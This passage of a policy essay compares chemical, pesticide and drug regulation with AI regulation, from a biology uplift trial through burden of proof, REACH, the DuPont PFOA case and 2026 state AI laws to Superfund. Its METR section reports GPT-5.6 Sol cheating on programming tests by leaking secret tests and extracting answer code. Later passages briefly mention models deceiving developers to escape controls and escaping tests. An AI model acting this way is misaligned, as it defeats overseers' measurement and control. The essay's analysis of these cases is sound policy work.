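Bommasani and colleagues are less critical of thresholds, calling them imperfect but often necessary. They recommend that lawmakers be able to change both the threshold values and the quantity being measured. Their view seems better for deciding which companies must test their models, because a developer can calculate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. A law that treated every model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as safe would be harder to justify, because nobody has established a safe level of compute by experiment, as toxicologists did for chemicals by testing doses on rats.

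### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI helps people do something dangerous. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

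The participants had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus of a kind researchers use to carry genes into cells, and measured RNA. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, four hours on how to use AI. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

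The main outcome measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

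The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It therefore doesn't show that AI was useless to the novices.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

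Hong and colleagues also looked for something like a dose-response relationship. Participants' use of the AI ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but it is fairly weak evidence because the interval again allows for a substantial effect in either direction. People also chose how much to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have asked it more questions. Toxicologists avoid this problem by assigning the doses themselves. A better experiment would do the same, randomly giving some people an hour of AI a day and others four.

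The models in the trial are now old. Most date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5, the newest model for most of the trial's final two weeks, was released on 7 August. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, a mistake that newer systems with special training in biology make less often. Users may also have become more skilled. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a solvent doesn't change between the study and its publication.

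The trial shows that high test scores do not reliably predict harm. The researchers had picked these models for their performance on biology tests, and frontier models had beaten experts on some such tests. Yet in the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial came closer to measuring risk than the tests did, since they measured only hazard. Calculating the risk would still require estimates of how many people want to make a dangerous virus and whether they could obtain the equipment that the researchers provided for free.

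### Three scores for one model

Programming tests are more realistic, but their results can depend on how the testers score them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR, a nonprofit research group, gives models more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculates a 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

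When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same testing software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

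| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving the cheating out is not neutral, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most. The interval therefore stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

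There are arguments for each end of the table. Counting a program that merely fools the tests as a failure makes sense for predicting how useful a model will be, because a company that ordered the program would not have received what it paid for. It may be the wrong default for judging danger, because finding and exploiting a hidden weakness in a computer system is itself a worrying skill, and the usual rule lowers a model's score for using it. As with the linear and threshold models, the choice of default determines the result, but here the disagreement is about observations already made.

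METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, on the basis of other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. That may well be right, but it is a judgement by experts and no longer a measurement. (Models that recognise a test and behave differently in it cause a separate problem.)

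### Outrage and delay

Some critics doubt that better measurement would settle much. Peter Sandman's 1993 formula is risk = hazard + outrage. He argued that experts look only at hazard, which others would call risk, while the public looks only at outrage. The formula can't be used for calculation because outrage has no unit, but adding the terms means that a low expert estimate of hazard does not cancel the public's anger.

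This explains why experts and the public can misunderstand each other about AI. According to the essay on forever chemicals, there is less quantified evidence for some of the AI uses that cause outrage than safety researchers usually want. Experts who wait for the numbers risk the loss of trust that Sandman warned about. But outrage is also an unreliable guide, and it can use up attention needed for better-documented harms, as the essay acknowledges. Sandman thought quantitative risk assessment was imperfect but "better than nothing," and he did not want to abolish it.

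The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was harsher. According to the same essay, he thought the search for ever more precise figures could become a permanent excuse for not acting on harms that were obvious to the people suffering them. Boyd has since supplied much of the evidence for this view. The pesticide chlorpyrifos stayed in use for more than a decade after signs appeared that it harmed the developing nervous system, and EPA acted only after repeated court orders. In 2008 Congress's auditors found that EPA's programme for assessing individual chemicals was in danger of becoming obsolete because it could not finish its assessments on time. Boyd attributes such delays to the fact that researchers can always do one more study and the method includes no rule for when an agency should stop.

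A developer could delay AI rules in the same way, by asking for another trial with newer models each time one ends, and after the Hong trial that request would be reasonable.

A decision made without numbers still rests on assumptions about how likely and how bad the harm is, and outsiders can't check them. ALARA, for example, required operators to do what was "reasonable" without specifying how much money they should spend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that companies were willing to spend very different amounts to avoid a given dose, and that these amounts were generally far above the agency's own published value. Those companies may have been right to spend more, but the rule hid the disagreement for decades. METR's three scores, by contrast, let any reader see how much the result depends on how cheating is treated.

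Recent events at EPA also count against simply giving up formal assessment. The deputy administrator has told staff to stop using the slow programme that the auditors criticised, and to have the agency's policy offices assess chemicals themselves. Boyd wanted quicker protection, but this change could instead weaken hundreds of existing rules, according to ProPublica reporting cited in the essay on forever chemicals.

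Nader's and Boyd's criticism applies better to some uses of numbers than to others. Toxicologists who divide by 10 and by 10 again don't know how much more sensitive people are than rats, but these factors let an agency set a limit without waiting to find out. AI has no agreed equivalent. Multiplying METR's usual score for GPT-5.6 Sol by ten as a safety margin would give 113 hours, less than half of what the model scores when cheating counts as success. Toxicologists can also check their factors against chemicals that researchers have studied in both animals and people, but AI has very few such comparisons, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. The biology tests overstated how much the models would help novices, whereas METR's usual scoring may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

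## Who must prove safety, and who holds the evidence

The burden of proof determines whether companies may sell a product before anyone knows how dangerous it is. They can sell it untested if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but they have to wait until somebody has tested it if the producer must show that it is safe.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 chemicals are dangerous. A test identifies 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. If nobody has to run the test, all 50 dangerous chemicals go on sale. If producers must show that each chemical passes before they sell it, only 5 dangerous chemicals go on sale, but 95 harmless ones stay off the market. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a dangerous chemical does, how useful a harmless one is, and how good the test is.

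### American chemicals after 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of the burden of proof with the regulator, EPA. The agency's first inventory listed about 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market, and companies could go on selling them untested. EPA could order tests on one of these chemicals only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made so much of it that many people would be exposed. A finding of risk required data that the agency usually lacked. By 2005, according to Congress's auditors, EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

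New chemicals got a little more scrutiny. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production but did not have to test the chemical first. Only about 15 percent of the notices contained health or safety test data. For the rest, EPA's chemists estimated the danger by comparing the chemical with similar ones. If the agency did not object in time, production could begin.

A company that tested its chemicals could only hurt itself, since a bad result might give EPA the finding it needed. The act also favoured old chemicals over new ones that might have been safer, because it required review only for new ones.

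### The asbestos ruling

In July 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, in stages that would end in 1996. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule. The same court annulled the methylene chloride ban 35 years later.

The act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The judges read this as requiring the agency to start with mild measures, such as warning labels, and show that each was inadequate before moving to a stricter one. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not worked out the costs and benefits of most options in between. The judges also wanted better evidence that the substitutes were safe, especially for brakes, where a poor replacement could cause road accidents.

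They were scathing about the costs. The last column below shows the cost of each ban per life that EPA expected it to save over 13 years.

| Ban | Lives saved | Cost (million dollars) | Cost per life (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Roof coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| The whole rule | 148–202 | 450–800 | about 2–5 |

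The judges observed in a footnote that toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans in the same period, about twice as many people as the bans on pipe, coatings and shingles would save. The judges had a good case against those three bans. But the rule as a whole cost far less per life saved, mainly because of the ban on brakes, which the judges also struck down.

EPA had spent a decade trying to restrict asbestos, one of the best-documented carcinogens, and lost in court. It did not restrict another existing chemical under this power until 2019. Asbestos use collapsed anyway, largely because of lawsuits, so the ruling probably did more damage by discouraging the agency from acting on other chemicals than by keeping asbestos on the market.

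Congress rewrote the act in 2016 and deleted the words "least burdensome". EPA must now determine whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, which it considers only when choosing a remedy. It can order tests without first finding a risk, must reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts, and must review older chemicals on a schedule. In March 2024 it used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to replace theirs. Industry groups challenged that rule too. In June 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the ban, but a month later it decided not to.

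For chemicals already on sale, the reform lightened the regulator's burden of proof but did not shift it to the producer. The methylene chloride ruling of September 2026 suggests that the burden is still heavy, even for a solvent known to kill people.

### No data, no market

In 2007 the European Union moved part of the burden of proving safety to companies through REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data. Chemicals already on the market also had to be registered, with a final deadline in 2018.

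The data requirements grow with the tonnage. At one tonne a company supplies data on the substance's basic properties and the results of simple tests, such as those for skin irritation and for mutations in bacteria. At ten tonnes it adds a study in which animals receive the substance for 28 days. At 100 tonnes the study lasts 90 days, and another examines effects on unborn young. Above 1,000 tonnes the agency can demand long-term studies. A company may leave out a test if it can justify doing so, for example with data on a closely related substance.

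By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances, and much of the information is in a public database. The American act produced nothing comparable. But many of the dossiers are poor. A substance gets its registration number once the agency has checked that the dossier is complete, and until 2016 software did most of that checking. The law at first required officials to examine only 5 percent of dossiers in depth, and now requires 20 percent. Most of the dossiers they examined lacked important safety information, though officials pick ones that look weak, so the share of all dossiers with such gaps is presumably lower. The company can usually keep selling the substance while it argues with the agency or carries out the missing study, which may take years.

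Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the decision-maker. REACH puts the first duty on companies, but only part of the second. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities still have to show that its risk is unacceptable. In January 2023, five European governments proposed restricting PFAS as a group, and three years later the agency's committees were still assessing the proposal. Companies need permission to keep using a substance only if it is on a short list of especially dangerous ones. To get permission, they must show that they control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it.

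### What DuPont knew

A company can also have the evidence and keep it to itself. From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, one of the PFAS, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that PFOA enlarged rats' livers, and recommended extreme care in handling it. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, warned that PFOA had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont looked at seven children of women who had worked with PFOA and found eye defects in two. It moved female workers out of the unit and did not tell EPA.

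In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water in communities near the plant and found PFOA in it. In 1991 the company's scientists set an internal limit of one part per billion for PFOA in drinking water. One local supply contained about three times that much, and the people drinking it knew neither the limit nor the measured level.

The facts came out through a lawsuit over a farmer's dying cows. Wilbur Tennant's land lay beside a DuPont landfill, and in 1999 his lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued the company. A judge ordered DuPont to hand over its files, some 110,000 pages, and Bilott read them. In 2001 he sent EPA a long summary. A later settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 people, and in 2012 the scientists in charge concluded that PFOA was probably linked to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

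Disclosure was already compulsory in this case, which people often cite as an argument for requiring it. Since 1977 the Toxic Substances Control Act had required companies to tell EPA immediately about information that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk. DuPont denied breaking the law but settled EPA's complaint in 2005 for $16.5 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had obtained under any environmental statute. That was about $700,000 for each of the 24 years since 1981, which a company of DuPont's size could easily afford.

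The DuPont case supports a stronger requirement than a duty to report, because the company decided for itself whether its findings were serious enough to report, outsiders could not see its files, and the fine was small. Bilott succeeded because a court ordered DuPont to hand over documents that its staff had written for each other.

### Publishing the numbers

Congress tried another kind of disclosure in 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, factories above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into air, water and land. The law sets no limit on the amounts, but EPA publishes them with the name of the factory.

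The first national figures from the Toxics Release Inventory appeared in June 1989. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than their competitors did. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

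Some of this reported decline may not have been real. Factories usually estimate their releases and do not have to measure them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with EPA's own air monitors in 2006 and found that the large declines reported for lead and nitric acid did not appear in the monitor data. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories falling below the size at which they had to report. Clean-air rules also became stricter in 1990, so some of the real reductions would have happened without the inventory.

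Still, the inventory cheaply got large companies to pay attention to legal emissions. It had advantages that would be hard to reproduce in AI disclosure. Pounds of benzene can be compared between factories and from year to year, and journalists could rank companies the day the data came out. De Marchi and Hamilton could also check the reports because EPA had its own monitors.

### Registering an AI system

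Leigh Dodds (2020) applied REACH to AI in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post he called a thought experiment. Companies would register systems for certain well-defined uses, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. They would test the systems by agreed methods, document their safety to agreed standards, and share data and the cost of collecting it. After some years, others might be allowed to reuse the trained models, much as competitors can eventually make a medicine that another company developed.

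He is mainly interested in how companies share data. Under REACH, companies that register the same substance share test results and costs so that nobody repeats an animal test. American law similarly has later manufacturers pay the first one for using its data, which rewards the company that did the research and avoids repeat animal tests.

Pooling safety data works for chemicals because one company's toluene is the same as another's. Two companies' face-recognition systems can differ in training data, design and error rates, so a regulator can learn little about one from a safety test on the other. The companies could instead share the test itself, for instance a large set of photographs with a balanced mix of ages and skin colours. Dodds concedes that only a small number of AI uses may have data needs similar enough for this, and that shared data may lose its value with time. The test data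 also has to stay out of the training data, because a model trained on it can score well without being any safer.

The proposal fits narrow systems well, but frontier models, which Dodds didn't have in mind in 2020, have too many uses to be registered this way. If a model could help someone break into computer networks, letting others reuse it after a few years would also be riskier than licensing an old medicine.

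### Approval before release

The strictest way to allocate the burden of proof is to make a company convince a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this approach, called approval regulation, as one in which the company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Officials can insist on good tests because they can refuse approval, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own.

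A drug company also has reason not to deceive regulators, because it earns most from its newest products and will need approval for the next one. This incentive would presumably be at least as strong for AI developers, who release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell then list the assumptions behind the system. The regulator can tell what the product is and who makes it. Scientists know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. Outsiders can see that a trial is taking place, and nobody can easily develop and sell a drug in secret.

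Fine-tuning a frontier model or changing the software around it can alter what it does, and it is unclear which changes make it a new product that needs a new approval. This also makes evidence harder to accumulate. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same molecule, but reports about a model may concern a dozen variants.

Requiring approval only at release is also a problem, because a model can do damage before anyone applies to release it, whereas a drug that fails its trials stays on a shelf and hurts nobody. Carpenter and Ezell made this point in 2024 with theft and copying in mind, but approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. They raise the possibility of requiring permission earlier, before a large training run or for operating a big data centre.

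Their most serious doubt is that the tests may miss dangers. Drug regulators mostly have a list of what can go wrong, but nobody has one for AI, so testers look for the dangers they have thought of. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none of the tests included a severe enough fall in house prices. In the example with 1,000 chemicals, a test that caught half of the dangerous ones would let 25 through with government approval. Buyers might then be less careful than if nobody had tested anything.

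Other obstacles look more like matters of money and organisation. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI had nothing similar. Even the FDA struggles to get evidence once a product is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 of them. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the computing power involved is hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible, and they expect better tests to remove some of the difficulties.

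That conclusion seems right for catastrophic risks, where the missing tests matter most. It is a less persuasive reason to do nothing about a specific, testable ability. A regulator that could not certify a model as safe in general could still block its release if the model broke into a practice network in half of its attempts, just as the FDA can refuse a drug that damages the liver without knowing everything else the drug might do.

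### Asking for evidence first

Some people would rather wait to regulate AI until its dangers are better documented. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, arguing that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics argued the same year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before legislators make major policy commitments.

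Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to publish about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never issued a public report on the causes. Only harms that are easy to measure get studied. Accidents in complex systems also often follow a long period without one. The shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded.

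They also quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that nobody should act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and the two sound much alike. The comparison proves less than it seems to. People ask for evidence in bad faith when they already have it, as the tobacco companies did, and in good faith when nobody has it, and both groups will use the same words. The authors are on firmer ground when they point out that five of the seventeen academics had ties to companies which their article did not list. (A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without giving them.)

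Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to move quickly on requiring developers to register models, write down risk assessments or report incidents, because these requirements produce the missing knowledge. If a compute threshold applies them to a company that should be exempt, the company has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

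By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures of this kind that they list, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence for policies that commit legislators heavily, and requiring a registration form commits them to little. The remaining question is whether the forms would contain anything useful. Casper and colleagues expect them to, because the documents can later be used in court. A company that must record its risks, and knows that a judge may compare its records with a competitor's, has a reason to manage those risks properly. Without such a duty, they note, lawyers advise engineers not to put dangers in writing. DuPont's files show how much can depend on what employees wrote down. But REACH gave companies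 a clear duty to produce data, and many still produced too little in their dossiers.

### The California report and its pesticides

After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, and Bommasani became one of the two lead writers of the resulting report. Published in June 2025, it moved a good way towards Casper's position. Bommasani and colleagues count history, simulation and reasoned prediction as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. They remark that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They recommend that developers publish more, outsiders test the models, the law protect whistleblowers, and companies report harmful incidents. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society.

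The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues cite are mostly about concealment. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research and paid for campaigns that cast doubt on them. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such predictions speculative. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI developers of the same thing. They conclude that publication is necessary but not enough, since a company can flood the public with misleading material, and that somebody independent should check its claims, an approach they call "trust but verify."

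Pesticides are their example of regulation that went well. Officials study how toxic each product is to people and wildlife and review it as the science changes. Farmers still get what they need, because the law allows conditional registrations and emergency exemptions. California also combines support for less harmful methods of pest control with fines for misuse. The state's farms took in 59.4 billion dollars in 2023, so farming has evidently remained viable under these rules.

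The pesticide example is a stronger case for strict regulation than the report suggests. Unlike most industrial chemicals, a pesticide in the United States must be registered with the EPA before anyone can sell it, and the applicant must supply the safety studies. This is approval regulation, but the report draws a lesson from it about combining support with penalties and does not recommend that AI developers should need approval.

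U.S. pesticide regulation works less well than its formal rules suggest. EPA took more than a decade to act on chlorpyrifos. A conditional registration lets a company sell a pesticide while it finishes some of its studies, and in 2013 Congress's auditors found that EPA could not reliably tell whether companies had submitted the missing studies. So an exception can weaken the burden of proof even where the producer formally bears it.

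Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited because software crosses borders, whereas pesticides, buildings and seat belts stay more or less where the law can reach them. They add that drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

### AI law in December 2026

Four laws now apply to developers of frontier models, or will within weeks. The table orders them by how much each demands, from disclosure at the top to proof of safety at the bottom.

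| What the company must do | Chemicals and medicines | The four AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Report or publish what it knows | Toxics Release Inventory | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| Also have an outsider check that it complies | Inspection of test laboratories | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Assess the danger and reduce it, to a regulator's satisfaction | REACH comes closest | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
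| Convince a regulator before selling | Medicines, pesticides | None |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers above its compute threshold with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. But each company writes its own framework, so the law mostly holds it to standards it chose for itself. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. His *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects when they speak out. That is a loss if the evidence is inside the company, because the engineer who notices a problem may not be protected.

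New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models no customer has seen. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says these summaries are due every three months.

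The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 went further by prohibiting a large developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much the same phrase as in the Toxic Substances Control Act. The final version, which Davis Polk's *New York joins California* dates to 27 March 2026, omits that prohibition. Without it, a company that openly describes a dangerous model and follows its own framework may well comply with the law.

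Developers are the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, and DuPont exploited the same weakness when it judged its own tap-water samples. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post on the act, lists among the reportable events a loss of control over a model and a theft of model weights, if either causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would fit neither description. California's law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and, in the developer's initial judgement, shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

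The reports are also confidential. New York exempts them from its public-records law, and California will publish only anonymous summaries. One reason is that a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But the Toxics Release Inventory influenced companies through shareholders, neighbours and newspapers, who could see which factory had released what. Only officials will see the full AI reports, so the effect depends on what officials do with them. In New York, a new centre at Binghamton University will help officials by independently evaluating AI systems and reviewing the frameworks that companies submit.

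Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and requires independent audits of developers' compliance. Chemical regulators have relied on outside testing too. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory near Chicago that tested pesticides and drugs for their manufacturers, turned out to have invented many of its results, and three of its former managers were convicted of fraud in 1983. Regulators responded with laboratory inspections and detailed record-keeping rules. An AI auditor paid by the developer could also be tempted to please its client.

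Two California laws signed in September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bar them from checking their own earlier work, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Developers do not need an audit to do business in the state, but having one can reduce their liability.

The European Union requires the most of developers. Since August 2025 every developer of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is classed as posing systemic risk, the developer must also test it, report serious incidents, reduce the risks and protect the model against theft. A developer above the compute threshold can avoid these extra duties by showing that its model poses no such risk, so on this one point the company has to persuade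 the regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines and, if necessary, order a model off the market. But the Commission has to make the case for using these powers, and the developer can release the model first. In this respect the AI Act resembles REACH after registration.

California may overtake it. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations from a new group of experts, summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set minimum standards instead of letting companies write their own, and would require independent testing during training, development and use. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals are not yet a bill, but Newsom, who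 vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, now wants powers beyond those of any current American law, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from their tests. The evidence arrived before a disaster did, which could mean that waiting worked, but it is equally possible that California was lucky that the first accidents were not disasters.

Federal law could still change this. As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a different version. The full text has not appeared, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI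 Rulebook* (2026), state laws that protect people better than the federal one would survive. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as better protection, for instance whether a state law with compulsory audits and a 15-day reporting deadline is stricter than a federal law with a three-day deadline but no compulsory audits.

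## Making the producer pay

The AI laws of 2026 mostly leave developers to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists have long proposed influencing such decisions by charging companies for the harm they do to other people.

### A price for pollution

The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts that he analysed externalities in 1920, before they had that name, and used factory smoke as an example. He proposed a corrective tax equal to the marginal damage, the harm that one more unit of pollution does to others.

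Suppose a factory releases 100 tonnes of vapour a year, and each tonne does $3,000 of damage to the neighbours. Preventing the first tonne costs the factory $50, the second $100, and each further tonne $50 more than the one before. Without a tax, the factory prevents nothing. With a tax of $3,000 a tonne, it prevents 60 tonnes, because preventing the 61st would cost $3,050. It spends about $90,000 and spares the neighbours $180,000 of damage. A tax of $5,000 a tonne would make it prevent all 100 tonnes, but it would spend $5,000 on the last one to avoid $3,000 of damage.

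Liability can produce the same result. If the neighbours always sue and win, and the factory can always pay, each tonne again costs it $3,000, and it again prevents 60 tonnes. A government that sets a tax has to know the damage in advance, whereas a court can measure the harm after it happens, provided that someone can prove who caused it and that the company still has money.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 Hooker Chemical buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar, with a deed that mentioned the chemicals and disclaimed responsibility for them. The board built a school there, and developers built houses around it. The Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022) describes how, by the late 1970s, chemicals were seeping into backyards and basements and residents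 noticed noxious smells in their homes. The state evacuated the nearest families in 1978, and hundreds more left in the following years.

Congress responded with the Superfund law, which President Carter signed on 11 December 1980. Illinois EPA's *History of Superfund* names Love Canal and the Valley of the Drums, a dump in Kentucky, as the sites that had caused the most alarm. The law combined Pigou's two remedies. A tax, mainly on oil and chemical companies, paid for a clean-up fund, and EPA could require the companies responsible for a site to clean it up or reimburse the government.

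The responsible parties include the site's present owner, its owner when the waste arrived, the companies that sent the waste, and hauliers who chose the site. Their liability is strict, meaning it applies however careful they were, and it is retroactive. Hooker broke no federal waste law in the 1940s because none existed, but in 1995 its parent company, Occidental, agreed to pay the federal government $129 million.

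Liability is usually also joint and several, so EPA can demand the whole cost from any one responsible party. Suppose a clean-up costs $60 million, companies A, B and C sent 50, 30 and 20 percent of the waste, and A has gone bankrupt. EPA can sue C alone for the full $60 million, and C must then sue B for a contribution. If the two split the bill in proportion to their waste, B pays $36 million and C pays $24 million, twice its own share. The rule makes the other polluters, rather than taxpayers, bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

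A company can escape liability for the whole cleanup by showing a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In 2009 the Supreme Court accepted such a division for a site in Arvin, California, where two railways had leased land to a chemical distributor. Their parcel covered 19 percent of the site, the lease had lasted 45 percent of the time, and two thirds of the contamination involved chemicals spilled there. The trial judge had multiplied these three figures to get about 6 percent, then added half as much again to allow for error, so the railways owed 9 percent. The distributor was insolvent, so the government had to bear most of the cost.

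### What Superfund achieved

EPA named the first 114 priority sites in October 1981. Companies have since committed tens of billions of dollars to clean-ups that the public would otherwise have paid for or gone without. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that clean-ups reduced birth defects by roughly 20 to 25 percent among babies born within two kilometres of a site.

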